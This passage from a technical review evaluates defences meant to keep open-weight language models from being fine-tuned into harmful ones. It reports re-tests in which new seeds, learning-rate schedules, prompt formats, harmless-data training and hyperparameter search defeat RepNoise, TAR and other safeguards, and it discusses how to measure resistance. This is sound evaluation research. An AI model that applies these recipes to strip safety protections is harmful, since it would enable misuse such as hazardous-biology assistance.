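To reach 60%, it would also have to improve on the robust questions from 34.7% to about 41.3%, which is still below the unfiltered model's 43.2%. It could therefore pass 60% on the full test and still count as resistant on the robust one. This is an extreme case, because even the unfiltered model answered only 73% of the shortcut questions correctly. The gap probably comes partly from shortcuts and partly from facts that the questions share.

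O'Brien and colleagues trained their weakly filtered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents on other subjects, and its robust score rose by only two points, the same as the unfiltered model's. So whatever the model learned in 126 steps was probably specific to WMDP-Bio rather than a general skill at multiple-choice questions.

These explanations are untested because neither paper varies one factor at a time. Researchers could settle much of the question by training the filtered model on the test questions and scoring it on the robust and cloze versions, or by training it on the biology documents at several learning rates and scoring it on the full test.

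It is also unclear how much of the 126 steps is due to filtering, because Rosati and colleagues did not report a step count for the unfiltered version of the same model. The 126 steps are 12.6 times the undefended Llama model's 10, but the two models differ in architecture, pretraining data and the learning rates that work well for them.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) rescaled weights in the filtered and unfiltered models in ways meant to leave their behaviour unchanged, then trained the models on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps. One rescaling raised the filtered model's final accuracy by 8.7 points, and another lowered the unfiltered model's by 17.3 points. Neither rescaling added or removed any knowledge, so how easily a model relearns depends on the numerical form of its weights as well as on what it knows.

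Neither number is a good estimate of how much training an attacker would need to get usable knowledge from the model. The 126-step attack shows that about 760 questions are enough to raise a test score, but training on exam questions may not make a model better at helping with laboratory work. The 10,000-step attack used more realistic material and failed, but it might have succeeded with a different learning rate or better-organised data.

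*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) avoids some of these difficulties by measuring how well the model predicts text. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained models on text with the medical material filtered out, and at intervals trained some of them to predict medical text badly. They counted the tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring each model to the same prediction error as an unfiltered model. At a billion parameters, the attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens for a model with this extra training as for one with filtering alone. The comparison uses a matched unfiltered model as its reference, and multiple-choice shortcuts can't affect the result. The experiment covers only small models and ordinary medical knowledge, so it doesn't show whether the same ratio would hold for hazardous biology in a larger model.

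## Independent re-tests that change the attack

The two attacks on the filtered model differed in too many ways to show why one succeeded in 126 steps and the other failed after 10,000. Repeating a designer's own test with a single change makes the cause easier to identify. Qi and colleagues did this for RepNoise and TAR, using the defended models the designers had released. They used only fine-tuning attacks, which both defenses were meant to resist.

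### RepNoise with shuffled data

RepNoise's designers presented the harmful examples in a fixed order and always took the attacked model's most likely next token when testing it, so their attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues reused the designers' code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier. Their only change was to shuffle the examples, using five random seeds.

With shuffling off, the re-test reproduced the published scores, each of which came from a single order of the examples. With shuffling on, the published scores fell within the range of the five runs, but that range was wide. At the two higher of the three learning rates, the most harmful run scored almost the same as the undefended model.

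This re-test raised the search budget from one run to five and kept the data budget at 1,000 or 10,000 examples. Each run made one pass through the examples in batches of four, which took 250 steps for 1,000 examples and 2,500 for 10,000. Qi and colleagues estimate that a run with 10,000 examples took about 9 × 10^16 operations. Five such runs use roughly 3% as much computation as the longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues.

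Qi and colleagues next replaced the designers' training program with a widely used one from the company Hugging Face. The RepNoise model then consistently became as harmful as the undefended one. One likely reason is a mistake in the original program, which trained the model to reproduce every token, including the request and the blank padding after short examples. The replacement trained it only on the answers. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training program, but according to their appendix, they also switched from taking the model's most likely token to sampling its answers at random, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the program's effect.

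Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the designers' test questions appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it, which could have helped either side. They built new, non-overlapping sets of 699 test questions and up to 4,986 attack examples. The RepNoise model and the undefended model again showed no significant difference after the attack.

Qi and colleagues trained the RepNoise model separately on two sets of 100 examples with no harmful content, for 25 epochs each, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. The harmful data budget was zero, and each run's 2,500 example passes took less than half the computation of the 10,000-example attack. RepNoise's designers had described their method as removing harmful information. Harmless examples can't supply that information, so much of it must have stayed in the weights.

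### TAR with new seeds, schedules and data

Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR by repeating four of its designers' attacks on biology knowledge and adding two of their own. All six attacks ran for 1,000 steps at the same peak learning rate. The table gives the results on WMDP-Bio, where the undefended model scored 71% and the TAR model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

| Attack | Training text | Batch size | Designers' result | Re-run |
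|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | biology to forget | 32 | no recovery | above 60% in the best of five runs |
| Large batch | biology to forget | 64 | about 45% | above 60% in the best of five runs |
| Short warmup | biology to forget | 64 | no recovery | above 60% in the best of five runs |
| LoRA | biology to forget | 64 | largely recovered | largely recovered |
| New schedule | biology to forget | 64 | – | largely recovered, consistently |
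| New schedule, other text | text to retain | 64 | – | largely recovered |

For the three attacks that the designers had reported as failures or partial successes, the figure they reported again fell within the range of the five re-runs. The best re-run of each attack came close to undoing the defence. These attacks used 6,046 passages of text, so a run with the larger batch went through each passage about ten times. Trying four more seeds took the computation of four more runs but no additional text.

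The short-warmup attack and the new-schedule attack differ only in their learning-rate schedule. The short-warmup attack gave widely varying results and sometimes failed, while the new-schedule attack worked reliably with the same estimated compute, about 9 × 10^17 operations per run. In the training records, Qi and colleagues found that under the designers' schedules, the first few updates to the TAR model were extremely large and its loss jumped, which probably damaged the model before it could learn anything. Under the new schedule, the jump mostly disappeared. TAR's resistance may therefore depend on an unstable start to the attack, which an attacker can largely avoid by changing the schedule. Hugging Face's training program also made the attacks on TAR more reliable.

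The last attack in the table used text that TAR's designers wanted the model to remember. That text should have taught the model nothing about hazardous biology, yet training on it restored most of the score. In some other runs, training on biology text also raised the scores for chemical weapons and cyberattacks, which biology passages could hardly have taught. Both results suggest that TAR hid knowledge without removing it from the weights. This argument assumes that the text in the last attack contained no hazardous biology. TAR's designers did find such material in one of their collections, but that was a set of conversations, and they removed it before training the model tested here.

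Zhang reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 MIT master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR made the model harder to attack than one without a safeguard, but the same attack succeeded from some random starting points and failed from others.

### The format of the test question

Some of the apparent protection disappeared without any change to the weights. WMDP-Bio's standard procedure gives the model a question with four options and checks which letter, A to D, the model assigns the highest probability as the next token. Qi and colleagues changed the text around the question by putting it in the model's usual conversation format and by adding a special marker at the start of the text.

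| Format of the question | Undefended | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Conversation format | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| Opening marker | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| Both | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

The opening marker alone raised the first TAR model's score by almost 16 points. In the conversation format, the model usually began its answer with a sentence instead of a letter, so the standard procedure missed some correct answers. When people or GPT-4o read the full answers and identified the chosen option, the score exceeded 45%. The model had kept much of the knowledge it appeared to lack on the standard test.

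*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that attacks without any fine-tuning also broke the safeguards on other models, so these attacks had a data budget of zero.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues measured 48% for an undefended Llama model, while others measured about 70% for a close relative. The format may explain the difference, since the same model in the undefended column scores 71% or 50% depending only on format. If the 48% came from a conversation format, the two baselines would agree.

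Tamirisa and colleagues released the second TAR model on 14 October 2024, after finding the hazardous material in their conversation data, and asked evaluators to use it. Qi and colleagues had already finished testing the first model, but they ran the attacks in the previous table on the second one at the designers' request. No format in the table of formats raised the second model's score, which shows that the repair worked.

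The defense also damaged the model in ways that a test confined to hazardous biology would have missed. When Qi and colleagues asked the defended model 100 basic biology questions, such as what microbiology is, it often answered in gibberish. It scored 4.8% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model, and 21.1% on a programming test, compared with 54.7%. It also fulfilled 18.8% of the ordinary harmful requests in HEx-PHI, up from 4.3%.

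### Claims that resemble a safe's rating

Qi and colleagues advise designers to claim less for these defences, but don't conclude that the defences are worthless. Certifiers of safes make a similarly limited claim when they rate a safe only against common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim about a language model would specify the tools (for example, fine-tuning all weights on biology text), the range of learning rates and schedules, the number of steps, and the number of attempts. Designers who want to claim more would have to test thoroughly against a wider range of attacks.

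Someone with a model's weights can copy them and restart the attack as often as they like, unlike a burglar, who has limited time with a safe and may get caught. A rating for weights therefore has to cover repeated attacks, which a safe's rating does not. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result over several random seeds.

A claim of resistance also has to cover the attacks people would really use. TAR's designers reported that LoRA attacks got through. Excluding LoRA would make their claim accurate, but it would leave out one of the cheapest and most popular ways to fine-tune a model. TAR's stated resistance was later reduced from thousands of steps to hundreds, which is a better way to narrow the claim because the new figure still describes attacks that people might attempt.

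Qi and colleagues still count a defense as progress if it protects only against accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless data, as long as its designers state that limit.

### TamperBench

Qi and colleagues examined two defences closely. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, ran the same set of attacks on each of 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and gave the attacker a much larger search budget. Five of the models were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had defended and released.

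For each model and fine-tuning attack, a search program ran 40 trials, choosing the learning rate, schedule, number of steps and prompt format of each based on earlier results. Every attack drew on 1,350 training examples and ran for 16 to 1,024 steps. Hossain and colleagues discarded any trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They kept the most harmful of the remaining trials, as measured by the StrongREJECT score, a judge model's rating from 0 to 1 of how useful an answer is for a harmful request.

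Eight of the nine attacks involved fine-tuning, two of them on harmless text. The ninth left the weights unchanged and took seven to eight times as much computation, so it ran once with fixed settings instead of 40 times.

Every model had at least one attack that brought its StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Among the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst cases ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The smallest models scored somewhat lower because they gave less competent answers. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 and the one with 8 billion parameters scored 0.84, although the two refused almost equally often. Comparing a small defended model with a large undefended one would make this difference look like an effect of the defence, so the undefended reference has to be the same model.

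Larger models were no safer. In a shorter search of 30 trials with only 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93. Their 8-billion-parameter counterparts had reached 0.81 and 0.83 under the same type of attack.

Another experiment varied the data budget while holding the search budget at 70 trials. With 64 harmful examples, the best attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored around 0.63. With 3,000 examples, about 47 times as many, they scored around 0.70 at a similar level of general ability. For a refusal safeguard, then, 64 examples and a good search achieve most of what the larger dataset can.

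### Why the ability cap matters

Without a limit on lost ability, the search finds attacks that look successful but badly damage the model. When Hossain and colleagues set the search to maximise harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. Most questions in this test have ten options, so 18% is not far above guessing. Such a model complies with harmful requests but probably can't give much real help with them. Raising the limit on lost ability from 10% to 20% noticeably increased some models' harmfulness scores.

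The cap corresponds to ρ = 0.9 in the definition of the break point, meaning that the attacked model must keep 90% of its original ability. The definition leaves open which model's original ability counts, and TAR shows that this can change the result. Hossain and colleagues measured each loss against the model's own score before the attack. The TAR model scored only 18% before the attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, but more lenient marking raised the TAR model's score only to 24%.

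An attacked TAR model could therefore satisfy the cap with a score of about 16%, below the 18% at which the attacked Qwen3-8B counts as badly degraded. Its worst-case harmfulness is 0.12 below that of the undefended model, but this figure may come from a model with little ability to help anyone. If the cap required the attacked model to keep 90% of the undefended model's ability, perhaps no attack on TAR would pass. However, a defence could then pass the test by ruining the model, so evaluators would have to separately report the defended model's ability before the attack.

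### Defences ranked under search

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three 8-billion-parameter models. They copied the designers' code for TAR and most of the designers' code for Targeted Vaccine. They checked most of the rebuilt defences against a test similar to one of the designers' own before running the full search. The right-hand column gives the average StrongREJECT score over the malicious attacks, or the difference between that average and the undefended model's.

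| Defence | Result in the initial check | Result after the full search |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | harmfulness score fell from 0.18 to 0.03 | within 0.04 of no defence on two models |
| CRL | success of a prompt attack fell from 15% to 5% | within 0.04 of no defence on two models |
| SDD | held against 10 examples; lost ability at 50 and 100 | within 0.04 of no defence on two models |
| RSN-Tune | no effect, even with the designers' code | within 0.04 of no defence on two models |
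| Targeted Vaccine | 7% harmful answers when 10% of the data was harmful | at least 0.70 on Llama, with most ability lost |
| CTRL | harmfulness score fell from 0.58 to 0.37 | at least 0.70 on Llama, with most ability lost |
| TAR | harmfulness score fell from 0.76 to 0.72 | 0.79 against 0.85 on one model, no effect on two |

CRL groups together the model's internal activity on harmful prompts so that the model can't answer them in detail, CTRL rewrites the training data, and RSN-Tune retrains a small set of neurons associated with safety.

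Every defence except RSN-Tune gave some protection in the initial check, so the designers' results are mostly reproducible, at least in direction, under conditions close to their own. But the benefit shrank or vanished once the attacker could search for better settings. This is least surprising for TAR, whose designers had themselves found only a modest benefit from its refusal version.

Some failures may come from how the defenses were reimplemented. Hossain and colleagues used 5 epochs for CTRL instead of the designers' 50 and raised SDD's learning rate fortyfold, in both cases because the published value didn't work for them. The loss of ability seen with CTRL also appeared when they trained on the same kinds of data without its rewriting step, so the method itself may not be the cause.

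To give the defender a fairer chance, they then weakened the LoRA attack to at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data and used a search program to tune the settings of two defences against it. Against this weaker attack, the tuned version of Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 and the Llama base model's from 0.56 to 0.41. A simplified TAR, which simulates one attack step instead of 64, cut the Llama chat model's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, the models still scored 0.82 or higher with every version of both defences.

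If the weak attack kept the total of 1,350 examples, it contained about 27 harmful ones. Booster therefore protects Qwen3-8B well against a few dozen harmful examples hidden in ordinary data, but barely protects it against 1,350 harmful examples when the attacker can choose the settings freely. The number of harmful examples, their share of the data and the number of steps all changed between the two attacks, so we can't tell from the results which of these defeated Booster. But a ranking of defences at one budget can't be assumed to hold at another.

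### What a search costs

A best-of-40 result requires up to 40 runs. In TamperBench, each run has at most 1,024 steps, so the full search takes at most 40,960. Even 40 short runs of 64 steps total 2,560 steps, more than two of the 1,000-step attacks on TAR combined. An attacker who reports breaking a model in 64 steps may have used most of the training steps on runs that failed. The search doesn't increase the data budget, because every run can use the same 1,350 examples.

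The cost of trying different seeds is easier to calculate. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of runs up to and including the first success is

E[N] = 1/p.

If a defence fails in one seed out of five, an attacker needs five runs on average to break it, and 14 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. The defence therefore multiplies the attacker's expected computation by five, if one run would have broken the undefended model.

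That factor is a rough estimate when it comes from five runs. If exactly one of the five succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for p extends from about 0.5% to 72%, so the expected number of runs could be between 1.4 and about 200. Five failed attacks in a row are compatible, at the same level of confidence, with a defence that fails up to 45% of the time. With three seeds, the number TAR's designers now use, the limit is 63%. The runs may also not be independent. If an attack fails because of a poor learning rate, new seeds won't help, and the attacker has to search over settings instead.

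A serious attacker could afford this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At that price, 40 runs would cost between several hundred and a few thousand dollars, and the attacker could do them all at the same time.

An evaluator who runs forty trials of each of eight fine-tuning attacks on 21 models needs 6,720 runs, while an attacker needs only one successful run on one model. This helps explain why designers have usually tested only a few settings, but it doesn't strengthen the claims they base on those tests.

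### Worst case or average case

TAR's designers originally reported the average over 28 attacks on each kind of knowledge. Qi and colleagues object that 20 of the 28 biology attacks used the same method on the same dataset with different settings, and only two used LoRA, which was the most effective. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 30% accuracy on WMDP-Bio and two bring it to 65%. The average is 32.5%, which looks like a strong defence, yet anyone who picks one of the two successful attacks recovers most of the knowledge. The average also depends on how many variants of each attack the designers include, so adding ten more that fail would make the defence look stronger without changing the model.

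For deliberate misuse, the worst case is the better measure because the attacker chooses the attack, and once one person has found settings that work, others can copy them or download the retrained model. The search may therefore need to be done only once per model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

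The average matters more than the worst case for honest users who fine-tune a model with whatever settings they happen to have. The released version of CRL lowered the average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but its worst case was 0.87, against 0.88 with no defence. CRL therefore seems to offer some protection against accidents but practically none against attackers. Hossain and colleagues also use the average over malicious attacks as a sign of how much searching an attacker would have to do. This sign is indirect, because each score in the average is already the best of up to 40 trials. The share of trials that succeeded would be a more direct measure.

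Worst-case scores have a weakness too, because the highest of 40 noisy measurements tends to be somewhat too high. It also rises with the number of trials even if the model stays the same, so a worst case from 40 trials can't be compared with one from five. Within TamperBench, the undefended models went through the same search as the defended ones, so the bias affects both about equally.

The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice between average and worst-case scores. Hossain and colleagues repeated their scoring with a smaller judge trained to imitate the main one. Under the smaller judge, the released TAR model averaged 0.41 over the malicious attacks and the undefended model averaged 0.76. This gap of 0.35 is almost three times the 0.12 gap between their worst cases under the main judge.

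### Thousands of examples and hundreds of steps

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, papers that introduce a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in tests by other researchers, the best defences have held for only several hundred steps.

The contrast is less clear than it sounds, because one figure is in examples and the other is in steps. At a batch size of 64, 300 steps is 19,200 example passes, which is well within "tens of thousands". At a batch size of 4, the 10,000 examples in the RepNoise test take 2,500 steps. Hossain and colleagues cite the same comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look more definite than the original wording supports.

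TAR's designers first reported that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps, and they now report 500. In the attack by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, the model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio after an average of 66 steps, about 8 times fewer than the current claim. The number of example passes (steps multiplied by batch size) fell by a factor of 80, from 32,000 to about 400, because the later attack used batches of 6 instead of 64. The later attack also trained the model on test questions, while the designers mostly used passages of biology text.

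## Measurements taken throughout an attack

Scoring a model after a fixed number of training steps shows how well a defence works only at that point. Two defences can change rank as training continues, as happened when O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with filtering the pretraining data. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions before any attack, but filtering did far better once harmful fine-tuning began. An evaluator can detect such a reversal by saving copies of the model (checkpoints) during the attack and scoring each one.

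### Running an attack until it levels off

Researchers who study image classifiers faced this problem earlier. An adversarial example is an input that makes a classifier give a wrong answer, often an image with changes too small for a person to notice. The attacker usually finds it by adjusting the image in many small steps, called iterations. A defence can look strong because the evaluator stopped after too few iterations.

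Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend plotting an attack's success against the number of iterations and continuing the attack until the curve levels off. If doubling the number of iterations raises success, the original attack was too short. They note that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. Many attacks on image classifiers level off within that range, though some have needed a million iterations.

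Carlini and colleagues also discuss attacks on image classifiers with no limit on how much the image may change. Such an attack should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the image with a different one. If it fails, they conclude that the evaluator has probably made a mistake in running it. Its success rate is therefore uninformative, and they recommend reporting how large a change the attacker needed. The break point is based on the same reasoning, applied to fine-tuning. Anyone with unlimited data and computation can produce a harmful model, so it is more useful to measure how much of each the attacker needs.

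The doubling check is harder to interpret for fine-tuning. Extra iterations on an image require only more computation, but extra fine-tuning steps require either new examples or repeats of old ones. A curve can therefore level off because the attacker has run out of new data, even if more data would make the model more harmful.

### Six defences over 3,375 steps

Zloczower and colleagues followed this advice in their long attacks on fine-tuning defences. They chose six of the fifteen methods in their survey: Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. They applied each one to four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. They attacked every defended model and the four undefended originals at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, for a total of 84 runs, 72 of them on defended models.

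Every run used the same 9,000 harmful examples and lasted three epochs, or 3,375 steps. The researchers saved 21 checkpoints per run, spaced further apart as training went on. The first came after one step and the last three after 1,557, 2,292 and 3,375 steps. At each checkpoint, the model answered 1,000 harmful requests that were not in its training data, and a judge model gave each answer a StrongREJECT score. The model also answered 600 questions from four multiple-choice tests, and its average accuracy measured general ability. Zloczower and colleagues plotted harmfulness and ability against the amount of training, and they call these plots "cost curves".

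These curves take a lot of work to produce. The experiment involved 2,016 checkpoints and about two million answers to harmful requests, including those from four more undefended models that the researchers attacked for comparison. The workload may be one reason most designers report results at a single budget.

Harmfulness was higher at the end of the attack than at release in all 72 defended runs, by an average of 0.372 (range 0.022 to 0.520). In most of these runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. The defences therefore often provided little delay and no lasting protection.

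The figure of 72 out of 72 shows only the direction of the change, since an increase of 0.022 counts the same as one of 0.520. Comparing the defended models with the undefended one is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after three epochs, and the undefended model scored 0.528. The largest gap was 0.013, so the defences made almost no difference to the final score.

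An attack could probably push Llama-3.1's harmfulness score above about 0.53. Hossain and colleagues reached 0.88 on the closely related Llama 3 8B by searching for good attack settings, although they used different test requests. The level at which a cost curve flattens depends on how the attack is run as well as on the model.

### Runs that damaged the model

Some attacks made the model more harmful but less capable, and one defence kept harmfulness low throughout. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate. The last column is the model's ability at the end of the attack divided by its ability before it.

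| Model and defence | Harmfulness | General ability | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 with Vaccine | rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | rose from 0.451 to 0.537 | 119% |
| Zephyr with CTRAP | rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | fell from 0.574 to 0.501 | 87% |
| Qwen3 with VAA | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | fell from 0.455 to 0.255 | 56% |
| Zephyr with VAA | never above 0.069 | fell from 0.425 to 0.378 | 89% |

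The attack on Llama-2 with Vaccine clearly succeeded, making the model more harmful and improving its scores on the ability tests.

CTRAP is a self-destruction defence, but on Zephyr the attack reduced general ability by only about an eighth, while harmfulness rose to 0.521. If a successful attack must preserve 90% of the model's ability, the final checkpoint narrowly fails, but an attacker might still find an earlier one that passes.

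The worst damage in the table came from attacking Qwen3 defended with VAA, which isn't a self-destruction defence. VAA trains the model to behave safely under small changes to its weights, with extra attention to the safety examples on which it does worst. By the end of the attack, the model's accuracy was 0.255, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. The model also became less harmful towards the end, probably because a badly damaged model can't give useful answers to harmful requests either.

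VAA's result on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the general pattern. Harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every checkpoint for all three learning rates. However, the defence had already made the model much weaker. Its ability score before the attack was only 0.425, about a third lower than undefended Zephyr's 0.664. TAR reduced ability even more in other tests.

The failed attack is also limited evidence that VAA is robust. Zloczower and colleagues deliberately used the same ordinary recipe against every defence, so that nobody could attribute the successes to a specially designed attack. But a real attacker would try something else when that recipe failed. By the reasoning of Carlini and colleagues, the next step would be to attack this model for longer and with recipes adapted to VAA.

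### What longer training can and cannot show

The experiment varied the training budget but kept the dataset fixed, repeating the examples in the same order in each epoch. The results therefore can't show what would have happened if the attacker had had 90 or 90,000 distinct examples.

During the first epoch, the number of distinct examples grows with the number of steps. At the checkpoint after step 104, for instance, the model has trained once on each of 832 examples. If it is already harmful, 832 examples were enough, but an attacker with only 100 might have done the same by repeating them. Separating the effects of steps and distinct examples requires runs with the same number of steps but different numbers of distinct examples. PATCHER's designers did this for their own method and found that more distinct examples weakened its protection, while longer training on the same ones did not.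 If other defences behave similarly, even a three-epoch cost curve could make them look stronger than they are.

A curve may flatten near its end only because the learning rate has fallen so low that updates are very small. Zloczower and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly after the warmup. In the standard form of this schedule, the rate would be about 28% of its peak by step 2,292 and close to zero at step 3,375. Comparing the checkpoints at steps 1,557 and 3,375 is therefore not a fair test of the effect of doubling the number of steps. A fair test would restart training with a schedule planned for 6,750 steps.

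The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can estimate a ratio to the undefended reference. Suppose checkpoints fall at steps 488, 718 and 1,057, and the undefended model is first measured above a harmfulness threshold at step 718 and the defended one at step 1,057. The undefended model could have crossed the threshold anywhere between steps 488 and 718, and the defended one anywhere between steps 718 and 1,057, so the true ratio for this recipe could be anywhere from about 1 to 2.2. More closely spaced checkpoints around the crossing would narrow the range.

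The researchers ran each combination of model, defence and learning rate with only one random seed. Earlier re-tests showed that changing the seed can reverse a conclusion about a defence, so small differences among the six defences may be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain an increase in all 72 runs. The researchers also used the 600 ability questions to choose settings for four of the defences, which may make these four look slightly less damaging than they are. They tested no defence that relies on erasing harmful information from the model's internal activity, and they adapted SAM-unlearning, which was originally designed to remove biology knowledge.

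### The tamper resistance integral

A full set of cost curves is hard to turn into a ranking. In TamperTest, Dahlgren and Muhamed reduce each model's behaviour during an attack to one number, which they call the tamper resistance integral (TRI):

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt.

Here t is the current training step and T is the length of the attack. Safety(t) is 1 minus the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, so a model that answers 40% of the questions correctly has a safety score of 0.6. Capability(t) is its average accuracy on the general tests MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC. Dahlgren and Muhamed estimate the integral, which is the area under the curve of the product, from measurements taken every 100 steps.

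Multiplying the two scores means a model must be both safe and capable to do well. The TAR model had an average safety score of 0.917 and an average capability score of 0.144. The mean of those numbers is 0.53, but their product is only 0.13. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply the scores at each step and then add up the products, because otherwise a model that was safe only at the beginning and capable only at the end would get credit for both. They also allow evaluators to raise either score to a power, which makes losses in that score count for more.

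The formula as written would give a total of up to 500 for a 500-step attack. The published scores are all below 1, so they appear to be averages (the integral divided by T).

The experiment covered eleven models and four attacks. Each attack lasted 500 steps with batches of eight, or 4,000 example passes. Three attacks used different collections of biology text, and the fourth began with harmless text and then switched to hazardous material. The researchers measured each model before the attack and after every 100 steps, using 100 questions from each test.

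| Rank | Model | Defence | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-3 Mini | none | 0.358 |
| 2 | Qwen3 1.7B | none | 0.334 |
| 3 | Llama 3 8B | latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B | none | 0.320 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | none | 0.316 |
| 6 | Llama 3 8B | circuit breaking | 0.297 |
| 7 | Qwen3 4B | none | 0.284 |
| 8 | Qwen3 0.6B | none | 0.277 |
| 9 | Gemma 2 2B | none | 0.212 |
| 10 | Llama 3.2 1B | none | 0.194 |
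| 11 | Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activity during training to make its safe behaviour more robust. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, an undefended model, ranked first, and a model defended with TAR, one of the best-known defences against harmful fine-tuning, ranked last. The paper gives TAR's score as 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the discussion, but TAR is last with either score.

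### How attack length changes the ranking

A made-up example shows how a score of this kind depends on the length of the attack. Suppose the product of safety and capability for defence A is 0.6 for the first 200 steps and 0.2 from then on. For defence B, it stays at 0.4 throughout. For an attack of T steps, where T is at least 200, A's average is

(0.6 × 200 + 0.2 × (T − 200)) ÷ T = 0.2 + 80/T.

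| Length of attack | A's average | B's average | Better defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| 400 steps | 0.40 | 0.40 | tie |
| 500 steps | 0.36 | 0.40 | B |
| 1,000 steps | 0.28 | 0.40 | B |

The defences are the same in every row, but an evaluator who chose 200 steps would recommend A and one who chose 1,000 would recommend B. The curves cross at step 200, but the averages cross at step 400 because they still include A's early lead. Between those steps, A has the higher average even though its model is already worse than B's. Leaving out the division by T would change the numbers but not the ranking at any length.

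At 400 steps, A and B both average 0.40, even though A's protection collapsed halfway through and B's never changed. The average doesn't show how much training the attacker needed, so readers have to check the curves for that.

Whitney, Song and colleagues faced a similar choice in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020), where they wanted to measure how useful a representation of data is for learning a task. They plotted a predictor's error against the number of training examples. One way to summarize this curve is to fix the number of examples and either read off the error or add up the errors to that point, which describes a dataset of that size. They prefer to fix the error and find how many examples it takes to reach it, which describes a predictor of that quality.

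The TRI corresponds to the first option and the break point to the second. Extending a run that has already crossed the threshold doesn't change its break point, but the choice of threshold can. If the combined score has to stay above 0.3, A fails after 200 steps and B never fails. If it has to stay above 0.5, A still fails after 200 steps, but B fails from the start. A threshold is easier to justify than a run length because the defender can decide how much harm is acceptable but can't decide how long the attacker will train.

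### When the attacker decides to stop

An average over the whole run is also the score a defender could expect if the attacker stopped at a random step. Real attackers, however, can save checkpoints and keep the one they like best. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that models sometimes recovered temporarily during an attack. Their integral counts such recoveries in the defence's favour, although a recovery makes no difference to an attacker who has saved an earlier checkpoint.

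A curve that reflects this would show the most harmful usable checkpoint so far. In the notation of the break point, with H(s) as harmfulness after s steps, U(s) as general ability and ρ as the share of the original ability U₀ that the attacker wants to keep, it is

best(t) = max { H(s) : s ≤ t and U(s) ≥ ρ · U₀ }.

This value cannot fall as training continues. The step at which it first passes the harmfulness threshold is an upper bound on the break point. For Qwen3 with VAA, the attacker would keep the checkpoint with a harmfulness score of 0.363 instead of the final one, which scored 0.241, provided the earlier checkpoint was still capable enough.

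### Ignorance counted as safety

A model can get a high safety score in TamperTest either because it resists relearning or because it never knew much biology. Eight of the eleven models have no added defence, so the attack had no deliberately removed knowledge to restore in them, and their scores probably depend heavily on what they knew at release. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3 may have done well because of its synthetic training text, and they point to the success of data filtering. If they are right, Phi-3's lack of biology knowledge does offer some protection, but its high score isn't evidence that the knowledge would be hard to add.

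The score can also fall as a model becomes more capable. If an undefended model has the same accuracy, c, on WMDP-Bio as on the general tests, its combined score is (1 − c) × c, which is 0.25 when c is 0.5 and 0.16 when c is 0.8. The lower score doesn't mean that an attacker needs less training to change the more capable model, though that model may well be more dangerous.

Random guessing is another baseline. On four-option questions, it would give a safety score of 0.75 and a capability score of 0.25, for a combined score of about 0.19. This is roughly what Llama 3.2 1B scored and higher than either value for TAR.

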